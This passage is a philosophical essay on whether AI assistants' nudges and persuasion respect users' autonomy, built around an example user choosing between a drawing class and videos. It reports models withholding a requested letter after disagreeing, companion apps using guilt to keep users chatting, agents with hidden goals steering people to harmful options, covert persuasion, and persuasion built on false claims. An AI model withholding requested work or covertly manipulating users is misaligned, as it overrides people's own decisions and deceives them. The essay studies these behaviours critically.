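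A cafeteria also has the same layout for everybody, so it can't adjust its nudges to each person. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, cites evidence that warning labels on sugary drinks have only a small effect on people who struggle with self-control, and a larger effect on people who don't, and who dislike the labels. An assistant that knew its user could show the warning only to people it would help. But Koralus objects that the public would find it much harder to hold anyone accountable for personalized nudges. If one person sees sugar warnings and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about. A general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be of little use, like a cookie banner. The data that help an assistant tailor its advice to Leah can also show when she is easiest to influence.

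Assistants also adjust faster than cafeterias. A cafeteria owner might move the salads once a year, while a provider can compare thousands of phrasings in a day, and the assistant can try a new approach as soon as Leah ignores the last one. Conversation has one great advantage over a shelf display, because Leah can ask why something is at the top of the list, but the explanation comes from the same system whose advice she is questioning.

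### An evening class

Suppose the provider thinks evening classes are better for people than videos, and has set the assistant to favour the classes. A free drawing class starts near Leah's home at seven. The provider is trying to affect her decision whichever method the assistant uses, so whether a method is manipulative depends on the other tests, which concern reasons, openness, pressure and what the assistant's relationship with Leah entitles her to expect.

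| What the assistant does | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons for going | Encouragement | Whether the reasons are true and balanced |
| Ranks the class first and explains why | Encouragement | Whether the explanation is the real one |
| Ranks the class first silently | Disputed: encouragement or manipulation | Whether first place gives a true impression |
| Books a place unless Leah stops it | Manipulation | Whether she agreed to this beforehand |
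| Leaves out videos | Disputed: harmless, manipulation or loss of an option | Whether she knows about the option and can reach it anyway |
| Plays on her loneliness | Manipulation, though mild cases are disputed | Whether it gives her a reason or just makes her feel worse |
| Withholds other help until she goes | Loss of options, and sometimes coercion | How badly she needs the help |

The assistant could tell Leah that the class is ten minutes away, that beginners are welcome and that she used to enjoy drawing. This is encouragement, provided it would also mention that the class lasts three hours. But plain reasons may not have much effect. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. When the explanation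 only mentioned recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate, people chose the greener options about as often as when it didn't. The greener share rose to 69 per cent when the explanation described the benefit, and to 67 per cent when it stated that other customers had made the same choice.

A provider that cares about results will be tempted to do more than give people plain reasons. Describing what recycling achieves still gives them a reason, but telling them that many other customers chose a coffee for its packaging does so only if that is true.

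#### First place on the list

Ranking the drawing class first and giving the reason is also encouragement. Some option has to come first, and if the assistant explains that it put the class there because Leah wanted to draw more, she can reply that she would rather not tonight. The explanation has to be the real one. If the college pays for first place, Leah needs to know that so she can discount the ranking.

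Silent ranking is harder to classify. On Levy's view, putting the class first is a form of advice, and it is honest if the class is the best answer to Leah's question. Klenk would call it manipulative if the provider chose the order only because people tend to pick whatever comes first. Suppose Leah has asked for something restful, and the provider puts the class first because it thinks classes improve people. The ranking then implies that the class best fits her request, which is false. A fair test is whether the provider would be willing to let Leah hear its actual reason if she asked.

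However, silent ranking may not change much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chat with one of five AI models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random and promoted them as sponsored.

| Promotion of the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Score for spotting them |
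|---|---|---|
| Top places in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted, and readers who noticed nothing scored zero. Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. They picked one slightly more often than that when the chat listed it first, but not significantly more often than on the search page. Persuasion affected their choices far more than position did.

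The labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion, which suggests that a small notice may not be enough to make steering harmless. But this doesn't show that openness is useless. Readers knew which books were sponsored, but the model kept praising those books, and nobody told them that the books had been chosen at random. Explaining to Leah why the class is first would give her much more information to use in her decision.

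The readers could swap their book for a dollar, both before and after they learned about the sponsorship. Before they learned about it, 30 to 39 per cent of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Persuasion therefore doesn't seem to have left readers with books they valued less. Afterwards, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points among those the model had tried to persuade.

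#### Leaving things out

Salvi and colleagues also compared the models' tactics and found that readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model warned them about the other books or described those books flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so the researchers could not rule out that the models used these two more with readers who were easier to persuade. Still, an assistant meant to fill the drawing class might do better by describing the alternatives flatly than by praising the class.

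The assistant could also not mention videos at all. Leah knows she can put one on whenever she likes, so she loses nothing, much as slot machine players lose little when a council stops renting out space for the machines. If the assistant tells her that it doesn't suggest videos, it isn't misleading her either. Leaving out a free film at the library would be more serious, because she may never hear of it otherwise. For a blind user who depends on the assistant to find anything to watch, leaving out videos could remove the option.

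Every answer leaves things out, but omission becomes manipulation when the provider uses it to create a false impression. If Leah asks for everything on tonight and gets a list of six classes, she will probably conclude that there is nothing else.

#### Booking unless stopped

Leah only asked for ideas, so the assistant doesn't need to book anything tonight. If it books her a place and leaves her to cancel, it relies on inertia and perhaps on her reluctance to let a teacher down. That is manipulation by most of the tests, even though cancelling takes one tap. If cancelling cost £20, the booking wouldn't even count as a nudge.

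The verdict would change if she had asked the assistant to book her something every Tuesday so that she couldn't talk herself out of it, because the assistant would then be carrying out her own plan.

An easy way to refuse helps only people who notice that there is something to refuse. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 people worked through an imaginary investment with a scripted assistant, and all of them asked it for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and did not point out the change. These 60 could read the letter and ask for corrections, but 45 sent it as a suspension. Of those 45, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, people who got the wrong letter did not rate the assistant as questioning their decision any more than people who got the right one.

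Some of the other 34 may have noticed the change and liked it, since 26 of the 60 people who got the right letter also came to prefer a suspension. Even so, the 11 give reason for caution about assistants that act for their users, because a user can approve every step and still end up doing something they did not decide to do.

#### Loneliness and goodbyes

If Leah has told the assistant that she would like more company, it can fairly point out that people at the class chat while they draw, which is a reason for her to go. It would be different if the assistant reminded her that nobody had messaged her since Sunday and asked whether she really wanted to sit there alone again. That would work by making her feel worse, and it would use something she mentioned in confidence. Noggle would hesitate to call it manipulation if the provider sincerely thought her sadness fitted her situation, but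 the pressure and the breach of confidence count heavily against it.

Some companion apps already use emotional appeals to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations with six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app, used none of these tactics.

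They then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and send it a farewell. When the bot replied with a polite goodbye, people sent 0.23 further messages on average. When it replied that it had one more thing to say before they went, they sent 3.60, and when it begged them not to leave, they sent 0.93. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The most effective tactic was also the least dramatic, so an assistant could probably keep Leah from her videos without mentioning that she was lonely.

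#### Withholding other help

Suppose Leah also needs help with a job application, and the assistant refuses to help until she has been to the class. This is a threat by Nozick's definition, while a free month's subscription for going would be an offer. If the application is due at midnight and she can't finish it without help, the threat leaves her no acceptable alternative, so it is coercion. If she only wanted a recipe, the refusal would be obnoxious, but it wouldn't be coercion because she could look the recipe up elsewhere.

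Assistants sometimes withhold work without being told to. Yang had six models talk with a simulated executive about removing a senior employee. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a letter that went against the position they had reached. The models withheld it in 73 of 270 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider instead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of its 45 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none. When five of the models got the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote the letter all 130 times.

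Asking someone to reconsider can be good advice, but holding back the letter in the meantime puts pressure on them. Consent matters here, as it did with the booking. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

### Whether the experiments measure manipulation

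All these experiments measured how much an assistant changed what people did, but whether the change counts as manipulation depends on how it came about. In the book experiment, the promoted books were picked at random, so the models promoted them whether or not they suited the reader. That makes the persuasion manipulative by Klenk's definition, but the 61.2 per cent who chose a sponsored book include people who would have picked it anyway. In the farewell experiment, the extra messages look like manipulation because people did not send them out of enjoyment, and most of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. But the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye, so it is hard to know how many had wanted to.

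Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring manipulation itself. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering people to a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

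In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3 per cent with the agent that had only a hidden goal, and 41.5 per cent with the agent that also had tactics. In the financial scenarios, about 60 per cent moved to a harmful option with either manipulative agent. The paper gives both 28.3 and 35.8 per cent for the helpful agent in the financial scenarios, so the size of the difference between it and the manipulative agents is uncertain. Most people thought the manipulative agents were helpful.

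The agents had hidden goals and people ended up favouring worse options, so it is natural to call this manipulation. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers decided which options were harmful and nobody faced real consequences from their choices. The finding that tactics added so little is useful for judging assistants, because it means a provider can mislead people by giving a capable model the wrong goal, without also teaching it tactics.

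Suggestions that appear while people write are harder to classify. In Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people in two experiments wrote short essays on public questions. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 of them wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that offered to complete their sentences with arguments for testing. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

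The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Telling people that the suggestions were biased, whether before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

That may be right, but the experiments were not designed to show how the suggestions worked. If they only reminded people of good arguments, a change of mind would be reasonable. Two findings count against this explanation. People who read the same arguments as a list shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. People who knew about the bias also could not correct for it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one way the suggestions might change people's views. People who get suggestions as they type stop searching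 their memory for ideas and instead judge and build on what the AI offers.

### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Sunstein, who helped to invent nudging, thinks AI could make it better. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people choose and that the law might authorise or even require. The argument, which McCord sets out before criticising it, runs roughly as follows:

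1. Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice largely because people know their own situation better than outsiders do.
2. People still lack information, and their biases lead them into choices that cost their future selves.
3. AI can learn enough about each person to supply the missing information and correct the biases.
4. It can also leave every option open, which matters because people care about different things.
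5. A Choice Engine can therefore improve people's lives while respecting their autonomy and dignity.

A Choice Engine might learn that Leah enjoys one video and regrets the next four, and suggest the class only on evenings when she is likely to be glad she went. This would be much better than a council that enrols everyone. Sunstein accepts that self-interested companies could use such systems to exploit the same biases, and wants legal safeguards. In an earlier article, *Brave New World?* (2025), he also says that Choice Engines might "nudge or require" people to take account of the costs they impose on others. On Raz's view, nudging and requiring are very different, because a requirement is coercive and would have to prevent harm to be justified.

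In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord replies that Choice Engines would be most dangerous if they worked. Mill also thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows only when people use it to make choices. Letting the engine pick one car does little harm, but someone who lets it settle every important decision for ten years may no longer be able to judge when to overrule it, even though they still have all their options. McCord thinks Choice Engines could increase "agency", his term for the ability to get what one wants, while eroding "autonomy", his term for working out what to want.

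This objection is serious for Raz as well. Autonomy in his sense requires mental abilities as well as options and independence, so an assistant could reduce it without manipulating anyone. But the objection doesn't apply equally to every choice. Leah may let an assistant pick her insurance because she would rather spend the time drawing, and Enoch is surely right that delegating such choices can be an exercise of autonomy. McCord's evidence also supports his conclusion only indirectly. He cites high-school students who scored 48 per cent higher on practice work with ChatGPT and 17 per cent lower in exams without it. This suggests that they learned less of the subject, but it doesn't suggest that they became worse at deciding how to live.

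His other objection is harder to answer. Sunstein wants the engine to recommend what people would choose with enough information and no biases, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Leah's evenings in front of a screen might be weakness of will or her way of recovering from a hard job. If the engine decides this for her, its standard of sensible behavior replaces hers. McCord adds that her tastes will then adapt to its recommendations, so it will seem to understand her better over time. The engine could instead ask her and let her change her answer. That would help a good deal, but only if she can still tell which of her habits she wants to keep.

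### Koralus's philosophy tutor

Koralus, who works at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, accepts that people will need help with a growing number of decisions. Refusing it could leave them overwhelmed, but accepting nudges everywhere would amount to "autocomplete for life". He also worries about how defaults affect learning. When employers paid final-salary pensions, people could sensibly accept whatever they were given, but that habit served them badly after the rules changed. A new default may suit present conditions and still leave people just as unprepared for the next change.

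He doubts that people would choose nudging assistants for themselves. He suggests that nobody would buy an agent that confronted them with gruesome health warnings they disliked, so such nudges make sense only if someone else largely controls the assistant. His argument goes too far, since people do pay for help with self-control, and Enoch leaves his chocolate at the office. But it is a good reason to ask who set the assistant's goals.

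Koralus would model assistants on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions about a subject but does not try to persuade them of the tutor's own view. New students often can't tell what that view is. The aim is a judgment that would survive the relevant questions, which Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium". For example, someone ordering dinner in a hurry might pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after long reflection. A large sign showing what is most popular today could make them worry about missing out and order something they wouldn't stand by on reflection, even though the sign removes no options.

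This is a better standard for an assistant than merely keeping every option open, and it answers McCord's worry because users do the judging themselves. To make it work, Koralus wants people to own and control their assistants, keep their conversations private, and be able to choose among competing systems.

The questions could become tiring. Leah asked what to do tonight, and she may not want a tutorial. Koralus only requires that her judgment would hold up if she were asked the questions, so she doesn't have to go through them all. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere.

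A harder problem is that the tutor chooses the questions. Koralus admits that a tutor's own view will guide this choice, and that questions can manipulate people, as the one-sided ones in the simulated shop did. He therefore requires the assistant itself to seek the truth, but Leah cannot easily check whether it does. A provider that prefers classes to videos could have the assistant ask whether she will be glad tomorrow that she went to a class. That is a fair question, as long as the assistant also asks how tired she is.

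## Rational persuasion by language models

A provider that prefers drawing classes to videos could have the assistant argue for the class and let Leah decide, rather than silently ranking the options or booking her a place without asking. Mill's harm principle doesn't restrict this kind of persuasion, and Raz's independence condition seems to allow it too. But language models now out-argue champion debaters, and it is not obvious that they do so only by giving people good reasons.

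### What makes persuasion rational

Blumenthal-Barby describes a standard view in medical ethics, on which influencing people by reason and argument is unproblematic as long as the influencer believes the reasons are true. But a sincere person can still mislead people or wear them down. A fuller definition of rational persuasion has four parts:

1. The speaker gives reasons that the speaker takes to be good ones.
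2. The speaker is truthful, both in each statement and in the overall impression.
3. The speaker is open about what they want the hearer to think or do.
4. The hearer has room to assess the reasons, answer them and say no.

A salesman who cites a survey he privately thinks is worthless isn't giving reasons he takes to be good. A surgeon who describes only the operations that went well may say nothing false, but still gives the patient a false impression. Someone who repeatedly mentions heart disease, as if by chance, to get a friend to go to the gym is hiding their aim. Someone who follows a friend around the house and keeps arguing, even with excellent arguments, leaves the friend no room to refuse.

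The definition allows appeals to feelings. A description of a beginner's first evening at the class might make Leah want to go, and if the evening was typical, the description also gives her a reason to. Kinds of influence can overlap. Blumenthal-Barby's example is an offer of money for joining a weight-loss programme, which gives people something to consider and also plays on a desire.

Rational persuasion seems the safest way to promote the good because it works only through the hearer's judgment. Suppose the provider wrongly thinks a drawing class would be good for Leah. If it books her a place, she may go out of inertia. If the assistant argues for the class instead, Leah can weigh the argument against what she knows about her own evenings, which is much more than the provider knows. But persuasion can also be non-rational. Fox (2016) objects that Brettschneider, who wants the state to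 persuade citizens of its values, is not sensitive enough to this danger.

### Tsai's objection

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even rational persuasion can be disrespectful. On this view, giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker does it out of distrust of that person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is that person's own business.

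Suppose Leah tells her brother that she has turned down a promotion to keep her evenings free. He doubts that she has thought it through, so he goes over the salary, the pension and her chances of getting another offer. Everything he says is true, he is open about wanting her to change her mind, and she can answer him. But she spent a month on the decision and didn't ask for his help. She could reasonably feel insulted, even though he has met all four parts of the definition.

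One reply to Tsai agrees that such persuasion is insulting but explains the insult differently. According to *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, whereas Tsai holds that it is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life. The reply's explanation fits the example well. If Leah had asked her brother to check her reasoning, she would have had little to complain about, even if he had made the same speech with the same private doubts.

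Another reply is that silence can be insulting too. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats reasoning with people about moral matters as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. A brother who said nothing because he thought Leah couldn't be reasoned with would show her less respect than one who argued with her.

The insult may also be mild. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi discusses the view that paternalists do wrong by substituting their own judgment for someone else's rational will. Leah's brother tried to change her judgment but left the decision to her. Bondy (2024) argues that rational persuasion is at most epistemically paternalistic, which roughly means that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the good of their beliefs.

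Tsai is right that a respectful method can be used disrespectfully. An assistant that argued for drawing whenever someone mentioned television would be tiresome, even if its argument was sound. It would be more insulting if the provider targeted only people who watched a lot of videos, much as offering cheap theatre tickets to only one housing estate is more insulting than offering them to everyone. If Leah asks the assistant to talk her into going out, the objection largely disappears.

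### From debunking to persuasion in general

The best early example of respectful persuasion by AI comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering that evidence. The others talked to the model about something else. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

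The conversations with the AI took about eight minutes and reduced belief by roughly 20 per cent, and the effect had not noticeably faded two months later. In the first of two experiments, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2 per cent of those who did not. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims true and none false. The conversations come close to meeting all four parts of the definition, and their results count against the idea that such believers cannot respond to evidence.

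Later work showed that the method does not depend on the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking. In three of the four experiments, people talked to versions of GPT-4o and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

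| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be truthful, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. People also rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for a theory than against one. After the false claims were corrected, people believed the theory less than they had at the start, so the damage was reversible, at least when the correction came immediately.

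The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Providers can therefore build a model that resists requests to mislead, but not all had done so.

### What makes the models persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which methods of persuasion work best by having 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position, usually for several minutes. The researchers then used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

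In these experiments, models became only slightly more persuasive when given personal information about people, which many fear AI will exploit to persuade them. The average gain was less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

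Rational persuasion should use facts, but the methods that made language models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, six or seven of the roughly 22 checkable claims that models made per conversation were inaccurate (29.7 per cent).

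The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims mattered most, and models that make more claims may get more of them wrong. If so, a provider could drop the falsehoods without losing much influence.

It is less clear whether conversation itself adds much. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. But Argyle et al. (2025) did not find that conversation or tailoring had much more effect than a single generic message.

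### Champion debaters and canvassers

People can also persuade one another with facts, so it matters how much better AI is at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of these, people typed messages to a partner about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether the partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 leading competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions and were paid to research them, and top performers could win £1,000.

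| Persuader | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Leading debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and cut its replies from almost 300 words to about 55. These limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

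The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, or about 1.6, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation. Yet the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and one with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had already collected over £800,000 for the same charity.

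Most of the influence faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

Other experiments have found language models similarly persuasive on political issues. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

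### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers set up a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

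The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert group heard much less argument, so this result doesn't show that honesty is ten times as persuasive as concealment. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. When the subject did come up, the chatbot usually spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured opinion immediately after the open conversation, when its effect was fresh. Even among people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the subject in the last day, the covert effect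 was less than a third as large as the open one.

The covert method also had a drawback for the chatbot's makers, since people in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues reasonably conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people strongly without their noticing.

For Raz, though, small effects do not make covert argument acceptable. He thought manipulation could express contempt whatever its consequences, and the chatbot hid its aim from people who relied on it. The experiment suggests that such a policy would do little harm, but this does not settle whether it would wrong anyone.

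### Is a flood of claims rational persuasion?

Suppose the assistant gives Leah 37 reasons to go to the class, nearly all of them true. She could check any one of them, but not all 37 before seven o'clock. In the debating experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, and their data do not favour any one of them. Each claim might add a little support. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one consideration that matters to a particular person. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

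Suppose a language model told to argue for a class gives Leah 37 reasons in its favor. If she changes her mind because the nineteenth is that the teacher is an old friend, she has responded to a good reason, even if she skipped the rest. If she gives in because she thinks nobody could have so many reasons and be wrong, she is relying on a poor rule. Twelve independent witnesses are more convincing than one, but the 37 claims all come from one model told to argue one side, so they are more like the testimony of a single witness.

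Long, fast replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. Opinions people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if this were the reason, the AI's influence should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, at least as large a share of the AI's effect remained, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

Presenting many true claims at once is therefore not manipulative in itself, but it fails as rational persuasion if the provider relies on people being unable to keep up. A good test is whether the list would serve its purpose just as well if Leah read it slowly tomorrow.

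### One-sided arguments

Carefully selected true claims can mislead people. In the three conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, most of the model's claims in favour of the theories were accurate. The version told to argue truthfully may have made few false claims, but it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points because it could put suggestive facts side by side and leave out the context.

Velez and colleagues also tested the effect of one-sidedness more directly. Before the main experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version made people's opinions 0.17 standard deviations more positive than the balanced version did, and some of the difference remained three weeks later.

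Arguing only one side is not always objectionable. A barrister does so in court, but everyone knows this and another barrister argues the other side. An assistant can also describe the Earth's shape truthfully without making a case that it is flat. Selecting which reasons to present violates a person's independence when they reasonably expect balanced advice and the speaker uses that trust to make one side's reasons look stronger than they are. This is a serious risk with an assistant, because Leah asks it for advice in private and nobody else is there to argue for staying in.

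### A speaker without convictions

Rational persuasion requires speakers to offer reasons they consider good, but it is disputed whether language models consider any reason good. GPT-4o argued for or against the same kinds of theories depending only on its instructions, and was almost equally successful either way. Klenk would call this indifference to reasons.

The quality of an argument does not depend on who makes it. A mathematical proof is just as good if a parrot recites it. A speaker's conviction matters mainly as evidence that the argument is good, since hearers assume that an honest person would not make an argument they knew to be bad. Hearers lack this evidence when a model's instructions determine which side it argues.

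Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to opposing political views when they thought an AI had written the message. This could help people listen to one another. But if they are more open because they assume that an AI has no side, a provider that makes its AI favor one side is exploiting a mistake.

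A practical substitute for conviction is a test of whether the model would endorse the argument without being told to persuade. If a fresh copy, asked neutrally, rates a study of drawing and long life as too weak to rely on, the assistant should not use the study to persuade Leah to attend the class.

### Tirelessness and numbers

A friend who argues for the class eventually stops, but an assistant can keep arguing every evening for years. This persistence could turn reasons into pressure. There is little evidence so far that repetition makes AI more persuasive. In the basic-income experiment, people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard over twice as many persuasive arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Those arguments were brief, however, and nobody has shown what years of sustained argument would do.

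The number of people a model talks to raises a different worry. If the 1-point shift were real and held for ten million users, 100,000 of them would change their answer. Even if every conversation were fair, one provider's opinion would have moved more people than any friend could. A widely used model may also repeat the same mistake to everyone, while the mistakes of thousands of friends giving advice tend to differ.

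Persuading millions of people does not by itself violate anyone's independence, since a good book can do the same. But the number of people a model reaches affects how much care its provider owes them. Scale also matters for Raz because valuable pursuits depend on others taking part. If every assistant recommended drawing, the local choir might not have enough singers, even though each person had chosen drawing for good reasons.

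### Facts and ways of life

Most of this evidence concerns facts or public policy. Anyone can check whether the moon landings happened. Policy questions mix facts with values, but people can change their minds about a tax without living any differently. Perfectionists want to know whether AI can persuade people to take up better pursuits, and the experiments provide much less evidence on that.

The charity experiment comes closest, since people acted on what they had heard. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also examines behaviour, in two experiments with 17,950 responses. Models can get people to sign petitions, but filling a conversation with information works less well for this than for changing opinions. Signing a petition or giving up part of £1 is also a much smaller commitment than joining a choir and staying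 in it for ten years. None of these experiments tracked whether people lived differently afterwards.

Persuasion about how to live may be weaker, because AI's lead over humans in the debating experiments was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and most people know a good deal about how they like to spend their evenings. But it may also be stronger, because someone who asks an assistant what to do tonight has raised the subject themselves. The covert chatbot failed partly because people rarely discussed anything related to basic income. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect that people may turn to assistants when choosing life goals or making long-term plans.

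AI may also be better at making people doubt their views than at giving them convictions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. If the same is true of personal choices, an assistant might easily make Leah doubt that her evenings are well spent without giving her anything she cares about more, which would be a poor result for a perfectionist.

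Truthfulness also protects people less in these cases. A fact-checker can confirm that the class is free, but not that drawing is a better use of an evening than a film. On Raz's view, there may be no common scale that ranks the two. An assistant that gave Leah only true reasons to draw could therefore still leave her with the false belief that she ought to draw.

### Limits on argument by assistants

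The most obvious limit is that an assistant should say when it is arguing for something and who wants it to. Leah could then treat its advice as she would a barrister's speech. But this openness may not weaken the assistant's influence much. "Sponsored" labels did little to protect the readers in the e-book experiment, and the open conversation about basic income was very persuasive. Disclosure is still worth having, because people have a claim to know what someone is trying to do to them even if knowing doesn't help them resist.

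An assistant should also avoid creating false impressions, even with true statements. This limit has the strongest evidence behind it, since telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and did not significantly weaken its debunking. But somebody has to decide what counts as misleading, and a provider that judged this badly could suppress an unpopular argument that later turned out to be right. That risk is a reason to let people question the assistant's judgment and see its evidence, but not to let the assistant mislead them.

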